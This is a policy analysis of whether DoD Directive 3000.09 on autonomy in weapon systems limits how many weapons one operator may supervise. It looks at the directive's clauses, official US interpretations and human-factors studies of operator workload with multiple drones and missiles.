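# Does DoD Directive 3000.09 Set a Minimum of Staff or Attention for Human Judgment over Force?

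## What the directive covers and what would count as a floor

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can pick out and attack targets with little or no further human input. The department first issued it in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon now plans to use cheap drones in large numbers, which raises the question of how many weapons one person can be in charge of before that judgment becomes a formality. The department could set a rule on crew size or operator workload, or it could leave the matter to whoever commands the unit and whoever pays for it.

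### A rule the Pentagon makes for itself

A DoD directive is a standing order by which the department's leaders set policy and assign responsibilities. It binds only the department. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations), the defense agencies and every other organization within the department. It does not cover manufacturers or foreign buyers. It affects manufacturers only through what the department agrees to develop and buy, and foreign buyers decide how to crew a weapon once its sale has the usual export approvals.

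The department issued the directive itself and can change it without a vote in Congress. A deputy secretary of defense approved each edition, Ashton Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, in which three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). The waiver does not cover the basic requirement on human judgment, but a deputy secretary could change that requirement by signing a new edition. A floor in the directive, such as a cap on weapons per operator, would therefore last only as long as the department's leaders wanted it. A statute would be harder to undo, and a Senate panel approved some statutory rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel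 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The directive covers weapons from design through testing to use in combat, and it applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The exclusion of unarmed platforms affects workload more than it may seem to. Suppose one soldier watches over four armed drones and sixteen reconnaissance drones. The directive applies only to the four armed drones, and the other sixteen, which compete for the soldier's attention, matter only so far as they impair the soldier's judgment about the armed ones. Because the directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, it may not cover software that sifts sensor data and proposes targets to an analyst, even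 where the analyst has only moments for each decision. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, argues that the Pentagon should treat that chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what they do after a person has activated them.

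Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy munition fits this definition. A person chooses the area and the moment of launch, and the Harpy circles there until it detects an enemy radar, then selects it as a target and dives on it.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 edition called this class "human-supervised". One example is the Phalanx gun on many US warships. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor at a console can stop it.

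A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself in, as long as the operator chooses the targets. The directive gives the example of a "fire and forget" homing munition. Its crew follows set tactics, techniques and procedures (written methods for using the weapon) to maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, finds only the target they chose.

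None of these definitions specifies a number of people or weapons. The Department of Defense defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which does not limit that person to one weapon. Even the semi-autonomous category, which seems the strictest of the three because a human has to choose every target, allows the operator to choose a whole group at once. A "specific target group" may be a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, but not a model of tank in general. One operator can therefore make one selection, send many munitions at many vehicles, and stay within the definition.

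### The editions, and the one in force

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) took effect on 21 November 2012. The department had to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. On 8 May 2017 the department published Change 1. A note in the amended *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) describes the changes as "administrative", updating titles and references, and the requirements on weapons did stay the same. But the amended version omits the expiry clause, which is presumably why the 2012 policy was still in force when its replacement arrived two months after the old expiry date.

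The replacement took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). It runs to 24 pages, up from 15. A separate Breaking Defense article attributed the added length to paragraphs of ethical principles for AI, a full-page flow chart of the decisions program officials must work through, and a new working group to support the reviews. It found no major new limitations. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new text an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, but agreed that it did not radically change the old policy. Since the official in charge and a leading critic agree on this, they are probably right about the broad picture. Individual clauses did change, and some of those changes concern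 the operator's job.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update, which put the deadline at 3 September, and called for annual reviews. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.)

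The memorandum leaves most of the new content open. The update has to account for rapidly changing AI and respect the chain of command. It also has to agree with a general policy that directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that someone can monitor the system and correct it when needed. Drafters could use the language on barriers to weaken the directive's requirements, or the language on control to write a stricter standard of supervision. The memorandum does not set a number of supervisors or limit what each of them may monitor. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was worried about weaker requirements. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders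 and operators to exercise judgment.

As far as the public record shows, the department has not issued the update. On 13 August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 and recorded no change. No public report of a new edition had surfaced by early December, three months after the deadline, although reporters were still covering the subject. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* had put the directive at the center of an argument in Washington over military AI. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a single headquarters over the military's scattered drone efforts but did not mention a reissued directive. An unpublicized revision remains possible, and NSPM-11 also provides for a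 classified annex, but on present evidence the 2023 text is in force.

The memo Vincent obtained also set a 4 December 2026 deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields. So decisions about who will operate these weapons are moving ahead through channels other than the directive.

### Five possible answers

People who disagree about whether the directive "requires human control" often mean different kinds of rule. A text can affect the number of weapons per operator (the operator ratio) in four ways, or not at all. A swimming pool example makes the differences easier to see.

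| Kind of rule | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing floor | The pool must have one lifeguard on duty for every 50 swimmers. | The number of people |
| Workload floor | In a one-hour lesson, the instructor must give each learner ten minutes of undivided attention. | Human time per learner, and so a maximum of six learners |
| Performance standard | A lifeguard must be able to reach any swimmer within 20 seconds. | A result, by whatever means |
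| Procedural requirement | Before each season the manager must review whether the pool has enough lifeguards. | That someone considers the question |
| Nothing | Lifeguards must wear red shirts. | Nothing about numbers or attention |

In a military directive, "No operator may control more than four armed drones" would be a staffing floor. "An operator must have at least thirty seconds to consider each proposed target" would be a workload floor. It contains no ratio, but it would limit the operator to 120 targets an hour.

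A performance standard is harder to judge because it can be strict or empty depending on facts outside the text. A rule that a lifeguard must be able to reach any swimmer within twenty seconds implies several lifeguards at a large pool and one at a small pool. Deriving a staffing number from it requires knowing the size of the pool and how fast lifeguards swim. For weapons, the corresponding facts are how often each weapon needs a decision, how long a decision takes, and how late an intervention can come and still prevent the harm. These facts change. Better software may reduce the number of decisions, and the same standard would then permit more weapons per operator. This flexibility can make sense for a department whose weapons range from ship-defense guns to homing missiles, since a single ratio would suit few of them. But because the standard depends on these facts, it protects nobody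 until someone tests whether operators can meet it with a realistic number of weapons.

One way to classify a clause is to ask when it would let a commander raise the number of weapons one operator supervises from twenty to forty. A staffing floor forbids the change if it caps each operator at fewer than forty weapons. A workload floor forbids it if the operator would no longer have the guaranteed time for each weapon or decision. A performance standard allows it if the required result is still achieved with forty. A procedural requirement allows it once the right person has reviewed it, whatever that person concludes. A clause that sets none of these doesn't restrict the change.

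Vague rules are harder to classify than the table suggests. "Staff must look after swimmers with appropriate care" could be a performance standard, since one lifeguard for a thousand swimmers would surely breach it. It could also require nothing in practice if the pool's owner alone decides what is appropriate. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is ambiguous in the same way.

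### A search for the obvious words

A staffing or workload floor in the directive would probably use a word such as staffing, manning, manpower, workload, fatigue or ratio. None of these words occurs in the requirements or the glossary of either edition.

The terms that most resemble a minimum of staff or attention all concern something else. The 2012 text uses "manned" and "unmanned" only to describe platforms and installations. The 2023 text provides for "workforce certification" for the people who test weapons, and calls for "minimum thresholds" of risk and reliability for the machine's performance. It also sets terms of employment for the working group, whose members must be full-time or permanent part-time federal employees or active-duty service members. The word "attention" occurs twice, once about the risks that testing standards should address and once in the instructions for where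 to send a request for review.

When a weapon needs senior review, the directive requires three named officials to approve it before formal development and three before fielding. It sets no comparable minimum for the people who will operate the weapon in the field.

The search is good evidence against a staffing floor, which could hardly exist without a number or one of these words. It is fairly good evidence against a workload floor, although a drafter could guarantee an operator's time without using the word "workload". The directive's references to time concern other matters, such as how long an engagement may last or how quickly engineers can reprogram a weapon. The search is very weak evidence against a performance standard. The directive requires that supervisors of certain weapons be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This requirement contains none of the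 six words, but an operator with too many weapons to watch could not meet it. The department must also design weapons to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and the glossary lists "human error" among the causes of failure. An operator too tired or too busy to notice a mistake is an obvious source of human error, even though the directive does not use the word "fatigue".

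## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

If the directive limits workload without using the word, it most likely does so in the opening sentence of its policy section. That sentence requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise. It covers every weapon within the directive's scope, including those that never go to senior review. The phrase about human judgment appears four more times in the 2023 text, and the glossary does not define it.

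The 2012 edition had the same sentence with "shall" in place of "will". Human Rights Watch thought the change might weaken the requirement, since "shall" signals a legal obligation and "will" sounds more like a prediction. A Pentagon official told a civil society briefing that nobody had intended a change and that using "shall" is against the department's style guide. That account is believable, and a superior who tells subordinates that they "will" do something is giving an order anyway, so any weakness in the sentence probably doesn't come from the verb.

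Suppose a service wants one operator to supervise forty armed drones. Anyone who argues that the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" forbids this has to show which word in it does so.

### The sentence, word by word

"Designed" puts the duty on the people who develop the weapon. To set a minimum crew, the directive would need a verb that applies to the unit using the weapon, such as "crewed" or "assigned". Engineers could build a console for forty drones with clear displays and a working stop button, and recommend a crew of four. They would satisfy "designed" even if the unit then assigned one person to the console.

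The 2023 edition gives the objector slightly more support. Under it, the military departments' work of designing such weapons includes developing "employment concepts" (plans for how a unit will use the weapon), doctrine, training, and tactics, techniques and procedures. The Department of Defense assigned the same work to the same offices in 2012 but did not connect it to human judgment. Where a weapon needs senior review, the officials who check the design must now also consider judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", a phrase that was not in the 2012 edition. A plan for using forty drones would presumably have to cover who operates them. The objector can therefore argue that the one-operator plan is part of the design and that the design fails. But the text still contains no number, and the service that wants the forty drones writes the plan.

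"Allow" is weaker than the "ensure" or "require" that a minimum would need. A console that can show the picture from any of forty cameras allows the operator to look at each of them, even if the operator looks at none. But "allow" can also be read more strictly, to mean that real people can exercise the judgment under real conditions. In this sense, an exam with two hundred essay questions in one hour does not allow thoughtful answers. Read this way, the word implies a performance standard, which a large enough number of drones would breach. The stricter reading seems better, because a purely theoretical ability would make the sentence pointless. It also fits the review before fielding, which must verify that the interfaces, training and methods "have been demonstrated to allow" the judgment.

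Two other provisions cover the conduct of personnel rather than the design of the weapon. Anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out the weapon's use must act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 edition reproduces, add that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This requires people to exercise judgment, whereas "allow" requires only that the weapon make it possible, but it depends just as much on what "appropriate" means.

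The phrase "commanders and operators" doesn't set a minimum number of staff, because it gives no count, such as one operator for every four weapons, and its plurals are generic, as in "a road for drivers and cyclists". The word "and" may matter more. If commanders and operators must each be able to exercise judgment, a weapon that leaves its operator unable to do so fails the requirement, and the operator's workload counts. But the department can leave nearly all the judgment to the commander if the two need only exercise it between them. The text doesn't settle which reading is right, although the looser one fits better with the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator intervention after activation.

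The directive uses the word "appropriate" where a minimum would specify a number or a way to calculate one. What is appropriate depends on the circumstances, and someone has to decide what those circumstances require.

The word "levels" could set a minimum if the directive defined a scale and specified the lowest acceptable level. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, outlined such a scale for United Nations delegates in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He adapted its levels of weapons control from research on how people supervise machines. The directive defines no scale, so "levels" means only that the amount of judgment varies.

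The directive does not define "human judgment" by the time, information or attention a person needs, so the term does not set a minimum workload. The words that follow, "over the use of force", leave open what counts as one use. Forty drones that each fire once require forty judgments if every shot is a separate use of force, but one judgment can cover all forty if the attack as a whole is the use of force. This may be the most consequential ambiguity in the sentence for the ratio of operators to drones, and the government's own reading leans toward treating the whole attack as one use.

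### The official reading

The United States gives the fullest statement of that reading in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

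Sometimes the appropriate level of human judgment is lower. The United States cited the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defense system, which can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It expected more such cases as the technology improved. On this reading, the objector has to show that this weapon, in this setting, needs more human judgment than the plan provides, and it isn't enough to show that assigning forty drones to each operator leaves less judgment per drone than before.

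The working paper also separates judgment over force from control over the weapon. It describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes that the system recommends. According to the United States, such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". This is probably the most useful passage in the official literature for deriving a limit on workload, because overload is one obvious cause of reflexive approval (boredom and too much trust in the machine are others). The US government did not say that such an arrangement would breach the directive, but it is hard to see what would if this didn't.

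According to the same paragraph, though, software that takes over basic tasks can leave the operator "more time to understand the broader situation". Taking control away from people can also serve their intentions, as when the US Air Force's ground-collision avoidance system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

That is true, but a unit can use the time saved to give each operator more drones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator has four drones and flying each one takes 12 minutes of attention per hour. Flying takes 48 minutes in all, which leaves 12 for judging targets, or 3 per drone. New software then cuts the flying to 3 minutes per drone. If the operator keeps four drones, the time for judgment rises to 12 minutes per drone. If the unit assigns sixteen, flying takes 48 minutes again, and the time for judgment falls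 to 45 seconds per drone. Under the governing sentence, the unit may choose either, unless 45 seconds is too short to be "appropriate".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives lawmakers much the same reading. It says the directive requires broader human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to employ the weapon, including a decision that the use will be careful and lawful. Contrary to frequent reports, the directive does not require manual control of the weapon. The research service works for Congress and cannot bind the Pentagon, and the primer quotes the 2018 working paper for the meaning of "appropriate", so it is not independent confirmation. A commander can answer all four of the primer's questions before launch, and none concerns the number of weapons per person.

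In Geneva, the US government also argued against turning its reading into a standard. When some delegations called for new rules to guarantee "minimum levels of control", the United States replied that new international standards were impractical because technology might soon make them obsolete. It preferred procedural requirements to minimums, saying that states should rely on "holistic, proactive review processes" guided by the law of war. The five questions it suggested for assessing a new weapon cover military necessity, unnecessary suffering, telling civilians from combatants, excessive incidental harm, and respect for existing law, but not the size or workload of the crew.

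A government can oppose an international minimum and still impose one on its own forces. The worry about obsolescence is also weaker for a directive that a deputy secretary can amend with a signature. But if officials had believed that "appropriate levels" already contained a minimum, the Geneva talks would have been a natural place to say so.

The 2023 revision moved a little further from the language of control, deleting several references to the word, according to Human Rights Watch. An official explained that "control" had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch preferred to keep the word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. The difference matters for workload. A person can judge an attack well in advance but can control a weapon only while it is operating, so a standard of control would be much harder to meet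 with forty drones in the air.

The deletions probably change little. The phrase that Human Rights Watch quotes from the 2012 edition was about hijacking ("loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties"), and the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the selection of targets.

### Can a commander do the judging at launch?

The official reading supports an argument that would make the operator's workload irrelevant for some weapons. It goes roughly like this:

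1. The directive calls for judgment over the use of force, and this is different from control of the weapon.
2. A commander who orders a launch is deciding to use force. By choosing the weapon, the area, the period and the kind of target, the commander settles how, when, where and why.
3. The directive names commanders as well as operators, so the commander's judgment counts toward the requirement.
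4. A well-tested weapon that stays within the commander's limits carries out that decision. It makes no new decision that a person would have to judge.
5. People can therefore meet the requirement before the weapon reaches its target, and it doesn't matter how busy an operator is at the moment of attack.

Comparisons with older weapons lend this some support. The United States pointed to an anti-radar missile, the HARM, and an artillery shell, the SMArt 155, which sense categories of target and steer themselves toward what they find. It argued that this "does not amount to a delegation of decision-making from humans to machines". It also compared using an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex to firing artillery at the same complex. An artillery battery can have many shells in the air at once, and nobody thinks each shell needs its own supervisor.

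In a later submission to the same talks, the United States (2020) described using autonomous functions to engage specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon. So in the official view, a commander need not know of each target to exercise judgment at launch.

The 2023 edition also strengthens the fourth premise by adding a geographic limit to the existing time limit. Weapons must now complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must stop or obtain further input from an operator. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new text, Scharre (2023) concluded that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

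The text firmly supports the first premise, and also the third if "commanders and operators" means the two of them together. The second is reasonable. The fourth is an empirical claim that holds for some weapons in some places. A munition that attacks only military radars over open sea will probably do what its commander intended, but a drone that searches for armed men in a town may encounter a situation the commander never considered.

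The main reply is that judgment at launch also takes time and information. Someone has to know what is in the area, who might enter it, and how the weapon will behave there. A commander who approves forty launches in ten minutes has fifteen seconds for each. Unless the launches all belong to one plan that the commander studied beforehand, the problem of reflexive approval has only shifted from the operator to the commander.

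Judgment also goes out of date. The United States conceded that even an attack on authorized targets could be "unintended" if the facts had changed significantly since the authorization, and gave a cease-fire as an example. Somebody then has to learn of the cease-fire, work out which of the forty drones it affects, and call them off. This matters a great deal for a drone that circles for six hours, as does the workload of whoever is watching it, but hardly at all for a missile with a two-minute flight. A drone that pauses for an operator's input also needs an operator who is free to respond.

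A case from Afghanistan shows how much a decision can depend on what people learn at the time. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a mountain firefight in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

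The story is a problem for both sides. Ramos had several sources of information and direct command of the people shooting, and still got it wrong, so time and information do not guarantee good judgment. Ramos accepts that software able to flag contradictions between those sources might have helped, but argues that judgment in close combat means reading intent and context. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A commander who decided an hour earlier could not know which, because the child was not there yet. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, which is roughly where the fourth premise is most believable.

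The launch argument therefore works for some weapons, and the governing sentence sets no limit on the operator ratio for them. It fails for weapons that stay in the air for hours over people whose behavior nobody can predict. The directive requires limits of time and place, but it doesn't say how tight they must be for a commander's decision at launch to be enough.

### Vague or flexible

Human Rights Watch complained that neither edition makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who will determine it. The directive partly answers the question of who. For weapons that need senior review, three top officials verify that commanders and operators can exercise the judgment. For all weapons in scope, the military departments must certify that operators have the training to exercise it. But the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate. An outsider cannot tell whether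 the forty-drone plan complies by comparing it with the text, and two conscientious officials could both read the text correctly and still disagree.

The standard that Human Rights Watch prefers, "meaningful human control", would not set a minimum of staff or attention either. "Meaningful" needs about as much interpretation as "appropriate", though "control" would at least put the focus on the time when the weapon is operating.

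Those who worked on the directive have seen less of a problem with the phrase. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition, stressed that the 2023 revision left the sentence unchanged. He called the phrase a centerpiece of the US position at the UN and thought that a change would have been "very significant". He was explaining the phrase's diplomatic importance more than defending its vagueness, but his remarks suggest one reason to keep the wording, since a new definition at home would have reopened a position that American diplomats had defended for years.

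Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon included updating the directive, defended its flexibility more directly, telling NOTUS that the drafters wrote the current version to be adaptable to new technologies. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told the same outlet that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after it is finished. The international talks had the same problem. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) reports that Scharre told a meeting in Geneva that delegates were in their fifth year of discussing a technology that was developing extremely fast.

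The need for flexibility is a good argument against setting a single numerical minimum of staff or attention for every weapon, but a weaker argument against setting any minimums at all. Authorities set different speed limits for different roads and change them when they rebuild a road, but they still post a limit. A directive could similarly require each weapon program to set its own minimum.

Horowitz also told reporters in 2023 that the update was meant to ensure "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of the directive, according to Breaking Defense. It did not change how people understood the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." He told NOTUS that he is relatively unworried about the next revision because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. That trust may be well placed, but reliability is separate from workload, since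 a drone that never malfunctions can still propose targets faster than its operator can think about them.

### The claim that a human is "always in the loop"

In June 2026, with the revision under way, a Defense Department official gave NOTUS a much simpler account of the policy, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities.

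The 2023 directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". The Congressional Research Service applies it to semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets. It calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons "human on the loop" and other autonomous weapons "human out of the loop". The directive allows all three, subject in many cases to senior review. By these definitions, the official's statement is true only of semi-autonomous weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with the United States' 2018 statement to the UN that the requirement on human judgment reflected "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make targeting decisions.

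The official may have meant being in the loop in a looser sense. The statement also refers to "critical operational decisions" and places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the human operator and the chain of command. If being in the loop only means that a person activates the weapon and is accountable for the result, the claim is correct, but it would be correct whether each operator had four drones or four hundred.

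Even the strict meaning of "in the loop" would not give the objector a numerical minimum for staff or attention. An operator who personally approves every target for forty drones is in the loop for all forty, even if some targets get only two seconds of thought.

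## What the operator must be able to do, and how much work that permits

Four other provisions describe more concretely what an operator must be able to do. They cover the operator's display, limits on an attack's time and area, the ability to stop a supervised weapon, and the prevention of failures. If one person controlling forty drones could not do what a provision describes, that provision would indirectly limit how many drones one operator could control.

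### The operator's display

The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives "transparent feedback on system status", and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The stated purpose, in the same clause, is to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets.

The actual requirements are the three features of the interface, and a console can have all three while its operator is hopelessly overloaded. "Informed" seems to imply that the operator must have some time, since nobody can make an informed decision about a target after a two-second look, but the word is part of the statement of purpose.

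The clause still gives some help to someone who objects to the forty-drone plan, because whether people can readily understand a display depends on how much is on it. If trained operators can't follow what is happening with forty drones running, the interface doesn't meet the clause. The clause is therefore a performance standard, but a weak one, because a display can be easy to follow and still leave operators no time to think.

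The Department of Defense used nearly the same words in 2012, with "traceable" in place of "transparent". The 2023 edition adds the example that the interface should clearly indicate which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. This could help derive a limit, since any estimate of workload starts with a list of the operator's tasks.

The requirement for an off switch leaves open whether the operator stops drones individually or all at once. The console could have a separate control for each drone, but if each takes five seconds to use, stopping all forty takes more than three minutes. A single button for all of them would be much faster, but if only one drone is malfunctioning, it would also stop the thirty-nine that are working properly, which an operator may hesitate to do during a battle.

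### When a weapon runs out of time or area

Under the 2012 edition, a weapon that could not complete an engagement in the intended time had to terminate it or "seek" further input from an operator before continuing. Read literally, this allowed a drone to send a request to a busy operator, receive no reply, and carry on. The drafters probably didn't intend that. The 2023 edition replaced "seek" with "obtain", so a drone that receives no reply must terminate the engagement.

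This clause may be the directive's best protection against overload. If an operator can respond to only ten of forty drones in time, the other thirty have to break off. But the clause does not limit the number of drones per operator, because breaking off is always allowed. A unit with too few operators loses targets, and it can decide whether that loss is acceptable.

A unit that wants to avoid the loss can do so without adding operators. It can get them to answer faster, since the clause does not specify how much thought counts as "input". Or the commander can set wider limits at the start. Suppose each of the forty drones may operate for ten minutes before it needs renewed permission. The operator then faces 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. If the commander allows two hours instead, that falls to 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes. The longer limit cuts the workload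 to a twelfth, but it equally reduces how often anyone has to check whether the situation has changed.

The 2023 directive also changed the standard that testing, training and doctrine must meet for all of these requirements. They must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as required, whereas in 2012 they had to "ensure" it. The new wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

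### Stopping a supervised weapon in time

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon is the most promising basis for a workload limit, because operators must be able to stop such a weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if it malfunctions.

The operator therefore has a deadline. Suppose that a drone has started toward the wrong vehicle and will reach it in 90 seconds. An operator who is free can look at the picture, recognize the mistake and cancel the attack in 45 seconds. An operator who is busy with another drone for the first 60 seconds would finish after 105 seconds, 15 seconds after the drone hits the vehicle. The person and the console are the same in both cases, and only the person's other work differs.

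In general, the operator must be able to notice a problem, finish other work, understand what is wrong and act before the damage becomes unacceptable. Even a dedicated crew can fail to do this, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and each additional drone makes it harder.

The wording has some weaknesses as a limit. It appears in the glossary, so a weapon that does not meet it isn't forbidden. The weapon instead counts as an autonomous weapon without operator supervision, which in most cases means that it needs senior review. The definition also concerns what the design provides, so a weapon with a good console could meet it even with too few people at that console. The directive does not define "unacceptable". The 2012 definition was the same except that it used the term "human operators".

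For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles separately call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. This covers weapons that nobody supervises continuously, but it sets no deadline.

### Human error as a cause of failure

The duty to minimize failures could also limit workload, since the directive lists "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. An overloaded operator who approves the wrong target has made an error. That error may count as a failure of the weapon system even if the drone did exactly what its designers intended, because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's general dictionary, which has long counted personnel among a system's parts. Overloading the operator could therefore cause the system to fail.

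The 2023 edition explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never engaging targets. This rules out an argument someone could have made under the 2012 edition, that "minimize" meant getting the risk as low as possible and therefore giving each operator as few drones as possible. The explanation is sensible, since the safest weapon would be one that never fires. But it requires only an acceptable risk, not the lowest achievable one, and it lets the service weigh mission needs against that risk. If a mission calls for forty drones and the unit can spare one operator, the service can argue that some additional risk of error is acceptable.

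### Fan-out and utilization

These provisions would limit the operator ratio only in combination with facts about how much one person can handle, which researchers have long tried to establish. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes a military effort to have one person operate several drones, instead of the usual several people operating one, and notes that there were many experiments but few predictive models.

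One of the few early models was a formula for ground robots called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance. Suppose a drone can go 9 minutes and 15 seconds without attention and then needs 45 seconds of it. During those 555 seconds the operator can attend to twelve other drones for 45 seconds each, with a little time left over, which makes thirteen drones in all.

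Thirteen drones is an upper bound for a perfect operator. Each drone takes up 45 seconds of every ten minutes, so thirteen keep the operator busy 97.5% of the time, a percentage called utilization. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) report in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that several studies found performance deteriorates significantly above 70% utilization. A 70% cap would reduce the limit from thirteen drones to nine.

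Cummings and Mitchell argued that fan-out also omits the time drones spend waiting for the operator. People solve complex problems one at a time, so when two drones need help together, one has to wait. A drone also waits when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. So they added waiting time to the interaction time at the bottom of the fraction. If each drone in the example waits 90 seconds on average, the operator can handle five drones instead of thirteen.

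The formula assumes that the vehicles work on separate tasks, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) also do in their work on measuring teams of robots. It does not fit drones that attack the same convoy together well, because their problems are likely to arise at the same moment.

### What happened when people tried it

The best-known experiments used a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the setup. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the other showed which missiles could still reach which targets. When an urgent situation arose, the controller had to redirect a missile. In between, a simulated superior sent questions by chat, such as how many targets the missiles had already destroyed.

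Forty-two Navy personnel each had 8, 12 or 16 missiles to control. They performed significantly worse on three measures when they had 16. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The missile results also supported the view that performance drops above 70% utilization.

The experimenters had repeatedly told everyone that chat messages were the least important task, but many subjects unexpectedly answered all of theirs before turning to an urgent missile. Those who were still typing ten seconds after an alert tended to have lower overall scores. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and Cummings called the analysis exploratory, but it suggests that counting weapons isn't enough to measure workload. An operator with four drones and frequent messages from headquarters may be worse off than one with eight drones and few messages.

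A similar experiment did not confirm the figure of 16 missiles. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 University of Virginia students with the same numbers of missiles. They confirmed that the decision matrix, a display of the retargeting options, helped people decide, but not the earlier estimates of how many missiles a person could handle. The students may have differed from the sailors in a relevant way, or the earlier estimates may have been too specific to one experiment. Either way, a rule of "no more than twelve missiles" would have had weak support.

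Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment is closer to the directive's idea of a supervised weapon. Each of twelve people supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defenses. Nine of the twelve were active-duty officers or members of an officer training program, and none had operated drones in service. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

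People's failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays in the fan-out formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest, at 36%, for the version with the veto.

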